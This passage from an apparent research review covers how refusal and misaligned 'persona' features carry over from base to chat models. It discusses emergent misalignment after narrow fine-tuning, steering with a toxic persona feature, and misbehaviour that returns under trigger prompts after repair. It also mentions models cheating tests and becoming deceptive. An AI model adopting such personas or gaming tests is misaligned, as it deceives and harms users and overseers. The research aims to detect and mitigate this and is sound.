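At the last token of the request, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token of the template, the median ratio was 0.87 in versions where refusal remained strong and 0.38 in versions where it had weakened. In the latter group, the gap between the mean scores typically fell to 0.53 of its original size and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. Together these changes give a ratio of $0.53/1.30 = 0.41$, close to the median of 0.38.

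Fine-tuning causes some general disturbance at the template's last token. A classifier for request length, an unrelated property, also got worse there. Its ratio was 0.72 where refusal had held up and 0.58 where refusal had weakened. The harmfulness ratio fell much more sharply as refusal weakened, so general disturbance explains only part of the change.

This is the best evidence that training can change refusal while leaving the recognition of harm intact, though it has two limits. A classifier shows that the activations contain information about harm, but not that the model uses it. Also, every model in the experiment began as a chat model, so the result describes how refusal weakens after safety training, not how safety training created it.

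### Which part post-training rebuilds

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) follows OLMo 3 through its training, including the step from base to chat model, and tracks both the refusal direction and a set of three directions that separate moral from neutral text.

The moral directions turned by about 40 degrees (a cosine of 0.757) between the base model and the supervised stage, then barely changed during preference training and reinforcement learning. The refusal direction changed far more, with a cosine of 0.155 between the base and chat models. Random directions matched to the model's activations gave at most about 0.07, so the similarity is above chance, but the base model's direction accounts for only $0.155^2 = 2.4\%$ of the squared length of the chat model's. Directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly,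 so noise doesn't explain the low cosine.

Reblitz-Richardson contrasts 0.155 with a cosine of 0.999 for the moral directions. However, the 0.999 comes from comparing checkpoints within base training. The fair comparison is with 0.757, which is still much higher than 0.155.

OLMo 3's base training included instruction data, which makes the model relevant to the contamination objection. Over the last 13 base checkpoints in the study, the cosine between the base model's direction and the chat model's refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Training on assistant-style text evidently doesn't guarantee that a base model will have the chat model's refusal direction. But OLMo 3's chat version refused only 25% of the requests in one of these tests, so the result might be different for a model with stronger safety training.

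A low cosine between refusal directions could also arise if the base direction mostly represents harm and the chat direction mostly represents refusing, as in the toy example. Reblitz-Richardson tested what the chat model's refusal depends on by swapping parts of its activations between 42 matched pairs of requests. In OLMo 3, swapping the part along 16 moral directions carried over 66% of the full effect on moral judgements but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Its refusal therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and not on most of what the model represents about morality. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 79% for judgement and 85% for refusal, so its refusals depend on moral content more broadly.

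The refusal direction also depends on the training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse, using three methods: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with written reasoning about safety, and the preference method ORPO. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those the other methods produced. The direction from fine-tuning with written reasoning differed most from the other two.

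Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the training method and not just the data. However, their data differed somewhat across methods, because ORPO used 11,179 prompts while the others used 20,000, and written reasoning adds more text. Either way, a base model does not determine which refusal direction its chat version will have. This is consistent with the findings that attempts to rebuild the direction from base-model SAE features have partly succeeded, and that crosscoders find refusal features that are mainly in the chat model.

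Post-training may change more than the decision to refuse. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers disabled refusal and pruned weights to reduce harmful output. Models with full safety training then produced far less harmful text, while Mistral's instruct model, which had no explicit safety training, either still produced it or lost much of its general ability. The paper concludes that alignment "restructures the internal encoding of harmfulness". The experiment tested how models *write* harmful text, which could change even if they recognise harmful requests as before.

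These results suggest that chat models inherit the ability to recognise harm from their base models, while post-training largely changes how they act on it. The change in how they act is better established, because Du and colleagues, Reblitz-Richardson, and Nguyen and colleagues all found that the refusal direction changes between base and chat models. However, the base versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 already had a working link from harm to refusal, so post-training does not always build that link from scratch.

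The evidence that chat models inherit their harmfulness direction from the base model is less direct. Zhou and colleagues found that base models distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but did not test whether the same direction survives chat training. Cao and colleagues did test whether a direction survives further training, but they started from chat models. The moral directions in OLMo 3 are not the same as harmfulness. The missing experiment is to train a harmfulness classifier on a base model's activations at the last token of the request, then apply it unchanged to the chat model.

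## Misaligned personas found with a base-model dictionary

OpenAI researchers used a base-model dictionary to investigate why a chat model becomes malicious after narrow fine-tuning. The dictionary contains a feature for toxic characters that became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction to the ordinary chat model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made such answers rarer. This is one of the clearest cases of a feature keeping its meaning and effect through post-training. Studies of open models support much of this account but find that the directions involved depend on the training data and method.

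### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code that never mentioned the security flaws. The tuned model then recommended crimes and praised dictators when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

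This effect is useful for studying transfer because the training data contain so little of the resulting behaviour. A model can't learn from insecure code what a villain would say about ruling the world, so the content of such answers probably comes from something it had learned before. Researchers can fine-tune a control model on secure code for the same requests to see which changes come from fine-tuning in general.

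Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the effect in many more settings in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any area made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. A version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the effect is not just a loss of safety training.

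Reinforcement learning also produced misalignment when Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written example, so the researchers suspect that training draws on a representation the model already has. The trained model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

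### From 2.1 million features to ten

To look for that representation, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of text similar to its pretraining data. Its dictionary has 2.1 million features, with 64 active on each token. They then applied the autoencoder, unchanged, to the post-trained GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning.

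They ran both models on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned behaviour, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature $i$, they computed the change in average strength:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

The averages cover all tokens except those of the system message. The researchers averaged this change over nine misaligned models and numbered the features from largest increase to smallest, so feature 10 had the tenth-largest. One misaligned model was enough to find the most relevant features.

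A feature can become more active without affecting behaviour, so the researchers used steering to test the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most. They added each feature's decoder direction to every token's activation in the original GPT-4o. For the most promising features, they adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and they kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. Subtracting these features' directions from the misaligned models' activations also made misaligned answers less common.

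The steering step was essential for finding the features that mattered. The final ten rank between 10th and 573rd by how much they rose, so checking only the nine that rose most would have missed all of them.

### The toxic persona

Feature 10, the "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. In ordinary documents, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chatbot conversations, it activates on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character.

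Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm or fiction, including one for sarcastically bad advice and one for scathing reviews. The toxic persona feature makes the model recommend more illegal acts without increasing its factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire does increase them. A feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, which also gave more absurd answers. A feature for understatement was more active in models trained on subtly wrong advice.

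The change in the toxic persona feature, even when measured on a single prompt, separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. This is less surprising given that nine of the misaligned models were used to select the feature. Models fine-tuned on human-written answers provide a better check. They sometimes gave slightly incoherent replies that were also misaligned, but the toxic persona feature was not very active in them. Someone relying on the feature alone would therefore miss some behaviour that a grader would call misaligned.

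The toxic persona feature can also become more active before misaligned behaviour appears. Wang and colleagues used sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of correct and incorrect ones. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. The feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the examples were incorrect and the misalignment score was still 0%.

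A simple threshold could produce this gap. Suppose an answer turns malicious when some internal signal exceeds 4, and the signal is normally distributed across answers with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 0.003% of answers would then be malicious. Raising the average to 1 would increase this to 0.13%, or about one answer in 740. A test that counted malicious answers among a few hundred would probably miss that change, although the average signal would show it clearly. Raising the average to 3 would make 16% of answers malicious.

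This makes the feature promising as an early warning, though the models trained on 5% bad data did not become misaligned on the test. The feature's rise in those models indicated the misalignment that more of the same data would cause. A developer would also need to know how often the feature rises in harmless training. In one encouraging case from Wang and colleagues, a GPT-4o fine-tuned on code that cheats its tests scored 0% for misalignment, but its toxic persona feature was more active, and other tests found that it had become more deceptive.

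### What the dictionary had to survive

The dictionary was trained without activations from a post-trained model, but researchers still used it to identify a concept that drives a tuned model's misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature responds to related content in ordinary documents and in chats, and its direction steers the post-trained model. Both its meaning and its effect therefore carried over, which good reconstruction alone could not have shown.

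Wang and colleagues expected the model's representations to stay similar because their harmful fine-tuning was brief. They suggest that researchers may need crosscoders after longer training. This caution applies to comparing GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning. For these ten features, the dictionary also worked after all of GPT-4o's ordinary post-training, which was presumably much longer.

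Like any fixed dictionary, the base-model dictionary could not be used to find a concept that harmful fine-tuning had created. The misbehaviour was also known in advance and easy to grade. As with refusal, the base model may have learned about misbehaving assistants from chatbot conversations in its pretraining text.

A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most. The researchers added each feature's direction back at 0.4 times the median activation length, and several of these directions re-aligned the misaligned models. Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o therefore involves losing some helpful-assistant features as well as gaining those of a villain.

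### Persona features in open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. It is less direct evidence of transfer from a base model because the Llama and Qwen dictionaries were trained on activations from the chat models, using text that included a small misaligned portion. The Gemma dictionaries came from Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, which both include some dictionaries for chat models. The study does show whether the OpenAI result holds beyond GPT-4o, with better controls.

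For each model, the researchers compared a version fine-tuned on subtly harmful answers with one fine-tuned on good answers from the same field (medicine, law or security). This comparison cancels out changes common to both kinds of fine-tuning. In all four models, harmful fine-tuning raised features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and lowered features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

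They then chose features by reading their descriptions and used those features to steer the well-behaved models. The table gives the highest rates of misaligned but coherent answers.

| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
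| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The strongest Gemma 3 feature activates on attempts to make the assistant "uncensored" or "evil", much like GPT-4o's toxic persona feature. Steering with features drawn at random from the same pool of 200 with large shifts almost never caused misalignment. In the three smaller models, the random features' best misalignment rates averaged between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.22% to 4.63% for the chosen features. So steering hard along just any direction that fine-tuning had shifted was not enough to cause the misalignment. As in GPT-4o, how much a feature's activation rose did not predict how well it steered the model.

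Subtracting features gave less consistent results than adding them. Subtracting a Gemma 2 feature for megalomaniacal declarations cut misalignment to about 1% in all three fields, but the features that had caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to suppress it across fields. If their effects were linear, subtracting a feature would lower the misalignment rate as reliably as adding it raises the rate. A likely explanation is that a model can reach misaligned answers by several routes, any of which is enough to cause them, so blocking one does little if the fine-tuned model uses another.

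So a feature that can cause misalignment may not be the one a misaligned model uses. The evidence for the ten GPT-4o features is stronger because they passed both tests.

Vetter and colleagues also raised features that harmful fine-tuning had lowered. Restoring a Llama feature for statements about the assistant's role reduced misalignment after medical fine-tuning from 22.9% to 1.7%. Restoring a Qwen feature for warnings about safety and consent reduced it from 20.7% to 2.5%. These results agree with OpenAI's follow-up on GPT-4o.

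### Tracing the features to web pages

If these features formed during pretraining, the web should contain text that activates them. Vetter and colleagues searched one million web pages from an open training dataset, because the four models' own training data are not public. They ranked the pages by average activation for each of 23 features that caused misalignment.

The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination, and first-person accounts of abuse. Features for sarcasm activated on mocking prose about almost any subject. These results make it plausible that the features come from ordinary human writing. The evidence is only correlational, though, because the search finds text that activates a feature, and different text may have created it.

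The researchers then tried to cause misalignment by fine-tuning models on these pages, lightly cleaned and paired with suitable prompts. The models often became incoherent, and at most 4.6% of their answers were misaligned. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the pages. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on these produced 10.4% misaligned answers, with less incoherence. Questions and answers inspired by random pages produced 4.0% under the same settings, so the subject matter contributed as well as the format.

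Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning links a persona from pretraining to the assistant role, and that question-and-answer data do this efficiently. This would explain why stories about villains are not enough, since a model can write a villain's lines without treating them as its own replies. The experiment can't yet separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the machine-written style, because the successful data had both.

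### Damage to other characters

In what Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Harmful fine-tuning would then move the Assistant towards a darker character and leave the other characters intact. Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that such fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent.

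Researchers asked four models to play 100 characters, such as a guide to Himalayan plants, and to answer a questionnaire about moral values in each role. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose one end of the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The models also gave less consistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly as the same character. Consistency fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the loss was not specific to insecure code.

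To look inside a model, they recorded one activation for each of 1,000 characters at every layer of Qwen3-235B. They then estimated how many directions the characters differ along, using the participation ratio:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one principal component. If three components each have a variance of 4, the ratio is $12^2/48 = 3$. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is $12^2/102 \approx 1.4$, because most of the variation lies along one direction. Adding the same toxic vector to every character would leave the ratio unchanged, so such a shift alone cannot explain a fall in the ratio.

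In the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the one after training on secure code. But averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only about half a percentage point. Each kind of code also had just one training run, and both runs badly damaged the model's coherence on open-ended questions. The model trained on secure code was slightly less coherent than the one trained on insecure code, so incoherence alone doesn't explain the larger drop after insecure code.

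Costa and Vicente acknowledge that collapse and the selection of a darker character can happen together, and they suggest that the toxic persona feature could reflect either one. The steering results favour a dark character, since adding the feature to an undamaged GPT-4o was enough to bring out the behaviour. But Wang and colleagues could have missed a collapse, because they ranked features by their average increase, which doesn't measure whether other characters had become harder to tell apart.

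### Fine-tuning as a push along a persona vector

Researchers can also look for a persona without a dictionary, by measuring how far fine-tuning moves a model along a persona vector:

$$s = \left(\bar{x}_{\text{after}} - \bar{x}_{\text{before}}\right) \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

In the earlier toy example, the vector for rudeness was $(4, -1)$. If fine-tuning moves the average activation from $(1, 2)$ to $(3, 3)$, the difference is $(2, 1)$ and the shift towards rudeness is $7/\sqrt{17} \approx 1.7$.

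Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2025. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that how far a model shifted along a persona vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much it then expressed the trait. They also proposed projecting training data onto these vectors to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning. Even training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made models more inclined towards evil.

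*Where is the Mind?* (2026) goes further, arguing that fine-tuning can be equivalent to steering. Fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector $b$ to the residual stream. If $b = \alpha v$ for an existing persona vector $v$, the result is the same as steering with strength $\alpha$, and whatever turns that direction into behaviour must already be in the model's weights. The argument is sound if the change is a constant vector along $v$. A strong correlation doesn't establish this, because fine-tuning could move a model along $v$ while making much larger changes in other directions.

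### Different data, different directions

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) find that models trained on different bad data often don't move in similar directions, which is evidence against one persona being responsible for all emergent misalignment. They computed a misalignment direction in each tuned model from the activations on its misaligned and aligned answers. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo chat model, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code.

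Removing the wrong direction even made misaligned answers more common. The OLMo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

These results are hard to reconcile with a single misalignment direction, but the models could still share some features, since two directions can share a component and still have a low cosine. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature became more active after training on either bad advice or insecure code, although the model trained on insecure code had the most distinctive pattern of active features. But two directions with a large shared component would not normally have a cosine near zero, so the OLMo result may reflect a real difference between models.

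Li and colleagues propose that a tuned model misbehaves most on prompts that resemble its training data. They used the original chat model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, this distance had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with the harmfulness of the tuned model's answers, so closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activations from either the pretrained model or the original chat model could partly predict how aligned a tuned model's answers to different prompts would be.

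Li and colleagues also argue against the persona account because telling a model to be evil did not reproduce the pattern. In four models fine-tuned on insecure code, the average correlation was −0.75, compared with −0.08 for the same models before fine-tuning with an evil system prompt. But the correlations with the evil prompt ranged from −0.66 in OLMo to +0.69 in Gemma, and OLMo's was almost the same as after fine-tuning.

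Both accounts could be right if fine-tuning activates a persona more strongly on prompts similar to the training data. Measuring the toxic persona feature separately on similar and dissimilar prompts would test this.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The method of fine-tuning also affects whether a model uses a persona direction. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-32B in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

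$$W' = W + BA$$

Apart from a scaling factor, the addition is the product of a matrix $B$ with $r$ columns and a matrix $A$ with $r$ rows. Here $r$ is the rank, and a low rank limits how the model can change. Drake and Eberstadt used a rank of 32 for the results below, which are percentages of misaligned answers.

| Training data and method | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, LoRA | 1.8% | 3.4% |
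| Insecure code, full fine-tuning | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice, LoRA | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Bad medical advice, full fine-tuning | 21.3% | 22.1% |

Training on insecure code caused some broad misalignment with LoRA and almost none with full fine-tuning, while training on medical advice caused a lot with both methods. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training relies on an existing persona as a shortcut. Misalignment reached 10.4% at rank 1 and was 1.3% at rank 64. Higher-rank updates also learned the training data better, so rank may not be the only cause. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 did not show this pattern.

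The contrast also doesn't hold for every model. Costa and Vicente describe OpenAI's fine-tuning service as updating all the weights, yet GPT-4o became misaligned when they used the service to train it on insecure code.

LoRA and full fine-tuning also changed the activations differently. On the answers used to find the persona direction, LoRA moved the chat version's activations slightly towards that direction (cosine 0.11), while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away (cosine −0.10). On a second set of answers, both methods moved the activations away, full fine-tuning more so. The difference between the methods is therefore more reliable than the claim that LoRA moves the model towards the persona. Even at a cosine of 0.11, only $0.11^2 = 1.2\%$ of the squared length of the change lies along the persona direction, so fine-tuning here was far from equivalent to steering.

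Drake and Eberstadt also give evidence that the direction affects the base model. They took persona directions from misaligned chat versions and added them to the base version, which shares only its pretraining with the chat versions. In the largest test, 3.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.9% for a random direction of the same length. On a separate set of 20 questions, the figures were 6.3% and 3.4%. These effects are modest but specific to the direction.

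Adding the same direction to the ordinary chat version produced no misaligned answers out of 800. A persona vector of the same length, made with Chen and colleagues' method, produced 11.5% misaligned answers. One direction for malicious behaviour may therefore affect a model even when another does not.

More surprisingly, misalignment increased when Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-32B away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. It rose from 19.2% to 28.4%, while steering in a random direction gave 12.0%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. They think training compensated by moving the model further towards the persona. Chen and colleagues had done the reverse to prevent a trait, adding the persona vector during fine-tuning so that training would move the weights less in that direction.

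## Where misaligned concepts are after a mitigation

Developers can repair an emergently misaligned model by training it on good examples, and a few dozen training steps may be enough. The repaired model then passes the tests it used to fail, but those tests don't show what happened to the concept behind the misbehaviour. The evidence mostly suggests that the concept stays where it was and becomes active less often. Chat models that never misbehaved have such concepts too, so this is less alarming than it sounds.

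### Erased, rotated or kept

A mitigation could erase a concept's direction, rotate it, or keep it but make it rarely active. Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and represents malice along $(1, 0)$. Its activation is $(4, 0)$ both when it answers a certain test question and when it processes a villain's speech. A later layer measures the activation's component along $(1, 0)$, and the answer is malicious if that component exceeds 3. A feature from the base model measures the same component, and a steering vector from the base model adds $(4, 0)$ to the activation.

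After the mitigation, the model answers the test question well, with an activation of $(0, 0)$. If the mitigation erased the concept, the villain's speech also gives $(0, 0)$ and the later layer no longer responds to malice. If it rotated the concept by a quarter turn, the speech gives $(0, 4)$ and the later layer reads along $(0, 1)$. If it kept the concept, the speech still gives $(4, 0)$ and the later layer works as before.

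| Measurement after the mitigation | Erased | Rotated | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model feature on the test question | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base-model feature on the villain's speech | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Later layer's reading after adding the base-model vector | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Later layer's reading after adding a new vector from the mitigated model | no vector | 4 | 4 |

After a mitigation, a model can behave well and the feature can be inactive on the test question whether the concept was kept, erased or rotated to a new direction. The base-model tools can identify a kept concept, but they give the same readings for an erased concept and a rotated one. Researchers need a new vector or dictionary from the mitigated model to tell those two apart.

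Real cases may be mixed. If the concept's direction turned by 60 degrees, the speech would give about $(2, 3.5)$ and the base-model feature would register 2. The feature would also register 2 if the direction stayed the same and the concept became half as strong. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions would distinguish these cases, since it would be 0.5 after the rotation and 1 without it.

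A mitigation might also stop the model from ever producing $(4, 0)$ but leave the later layer unchanged. The feature would then register 0 on every text, while steering would still give a reading of 4. The results would look the same if the model had kept the concept but nobody had tried the prompt that triggers it. No limited set of prompts can fully rule out such a trigger.

### Toxicity in GPT-2

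The idea that safety training bypasses bad behaviour without removing it is older than the work on emergent misalignment. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, a small base model, before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO). They trained it to prefer harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences over toxic ones.

They looked at neurons in the model's feed-forward layers, which add to the residual stream the sum

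$$\sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(k_i \cdot x)$$

The key $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ responds to the activation $x$, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron writes. The function $\phi$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. To find toxic neurons, the researchers trained a classifier on about 560,000 online comments and chose the 128 value vectors closest to the classifier's direction. Several of these vectors promote swear words or insults.

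DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The toxic value vectors barely changed, with cosine similarities above 0.99 between their versions before and after training, but the neurons that write them activated less. Tiny weight changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved activations away from these neurons' keys. For example, if the dot product of a neuron's key and the activation, $k_i \cdot x$, was 2 before training and the offset lowers it by 3, it becomes −1 and the neuron writes very little. Lee and colleagues then edited a few weights to make the toxic neurons activate again, and toxicity returned to its original level.

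This is unusually direct evidence that a concept remains after a mitigation. Value vectors are part of the model's weights, so comparing them doesn't require a dictionary. The comparison also starts from a true base model, because GPT-2 medium had no earlier post-training.

A later study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), supports the conclusion but not the mechanism. It repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, setting the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average strengths after DPO. In GPT-2, this lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465 on the study's scale, while DPO lowered it to 0.210. The toxic neurons therefore accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 ($0.080/0.335$), compared with 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma.

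The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half of them wrote less along the toxic direction after DPO, and the others wrote more. Giving only the neurons that wrote less their post-DPO strengths produced 85% to 121% of DPO's effect. The result can exceed 100% because this leaves out the neurons that pushed the other way.

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) reports that a few directions in the activations reproduce most of the effect of preference training. This is compatible with the results of Yang and colleagues, because thousands of small shifts can add up to movement along a few directions. Yang and colleagues also found that the value vectors in their four models kept cosine similarities of 0.99, and they conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked".

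Both toxicity studies suggest that the weight changes are small because DPO penalizes moving away from the starting model. OLMo 3 became less responsive to evil persona vectors at its DPO stage. Training without such a penalty, or for much longer, could change the stored directions more.

### Re-aligning GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues, who found the toxic persona feature with a base-model dictionary, also tried to repair a misaligned GPT-4o. They started from the version fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it on correct answers in batches of four. After 35 steps on secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. After 35 steps on correct health advice, the rate was 0.5%. They call this emergent re-alignment because good behaviour, like bad behaviour, spreads from narrow data.

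These rates come from 44 prompts and one definition of misalignment. On a wider set of tests, all the misaligned behaviours became rarer, but some had not fully returned to normal levels after 180 steps. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which measures eight behaviours separately, also warns that low overall rates can hide large changes in individual behaviours.

The repaired model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in the original domain comes closer to reversing the harmful fine-tuning, while training in another domain mainly stops the misbehaviour from spreading.

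"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" reports in an appendix that the persona features that had driven the misalignment became less active after re-alignment. After training on health advice, however, the toxic persona feature did not return to its baseline, although the model's behaviour was almost normal.

The feature's activity on test prompts would drop under all three hypotheses. The activity that remains after health training is more informative, because a base-model feature would not respond to a concept that the repair had completely erased or rotated by 90 degrees. The concept may instead have partly rotated, or stayed in the same place and become less active. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could run the repaired model on villains' speeches and steer it with the same feature.

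Another result from the same study suggests why so little training is enough. Steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it better at predicting all the sets of bad advice and worse at predicting almost all the sets of good advice. Training on good advice in nearly any field should therefore reduce the feature's activity. Once the feature is inactive on the training examples, there is little pressure to change it further and none to erase the direction itself.

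Narrow fine-tuning may also leave most features unchanged. In the four open models that Vetter and colleagues studied, only 7–27% of features showed any change in activity after good or bad fine-tuning, and a small fraction of the features accounted for most of the change. But a feature that is inactive on the test text before and after fine-tuning also counts as unchanged, so these figures don't prove that the other features were unaffected.

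Costa and Vicente describe damage in which a model has trouble keeping its characters distinct. A repaired model could still have this damage even if its level of toxic persona activity is normal, so researchers would need to test its other characters too.

### When misalignment comes back

If a misaligned concept remains after a mitigation, some prompts may still activate it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. They then added a system prompt telling it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, which made the questions resemble the insecure-code training data. The rate of misaligned answers rose about tenfold, to 0.41%. An ordinary GPT-4o gave no misaligned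 answers with the same prompt.

The rise is based on very few answers. The researchers asked eight questions 100 times each in three training runs, so 0.41% is about 10 answers out of 2,400. The effect was much larger when they mixed the two kinds of data in one training run. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions but 22.3% of questions with the coding prompt.

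In another version, the training data contained recipes, and only those with fish or seafood were poisonous. GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

These mixtures are meant to prevent misalignment rather than repair it, but they show how easily standard tests can miss a behaviour tied to a particular context. When the behaviour returns on cue, that is strong evidence that it was not completely erased. The experiments did not measure activations, so they can't show whether the underlying direction stayed the same or rotated.

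Retraining a repaired model on bad data is another way to look for traces of misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover within about 40 safe examples and then to resist the second round of risky advice. This apparent resistance came from the data, in which the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the repaired model became misaligned again.

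They also write that the rapid recovery largely disappeared after this correction, but they describe the length-matched model as re-aligning soon after the switch to safe data. Their evidence against lasting resistance is clearer than their evidence against rapid recovery.

Bad training can misalign both the original model and a repaired one, so misaligning the repaired model again doesn't prove that it retained any of its earlier misalignment. A better test would compare how much bad data each model needs to become misaligned. If the repaired model needs less, it probably retained some of that misalignment.

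Repair can also be much less complete than it was in GPT-4o. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They asked it unrelated questions about other pictures. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question.

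| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Original chat model | 1.37 |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 70.71 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, then steering | 50.36 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, then benign fine-tuning | 40.79 |

The benign data were about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated field. For the steering vector, the researchers took the average difference between the misaligned and original models' activations and subtracted it during generation. Neither method came close to restoring the original model.

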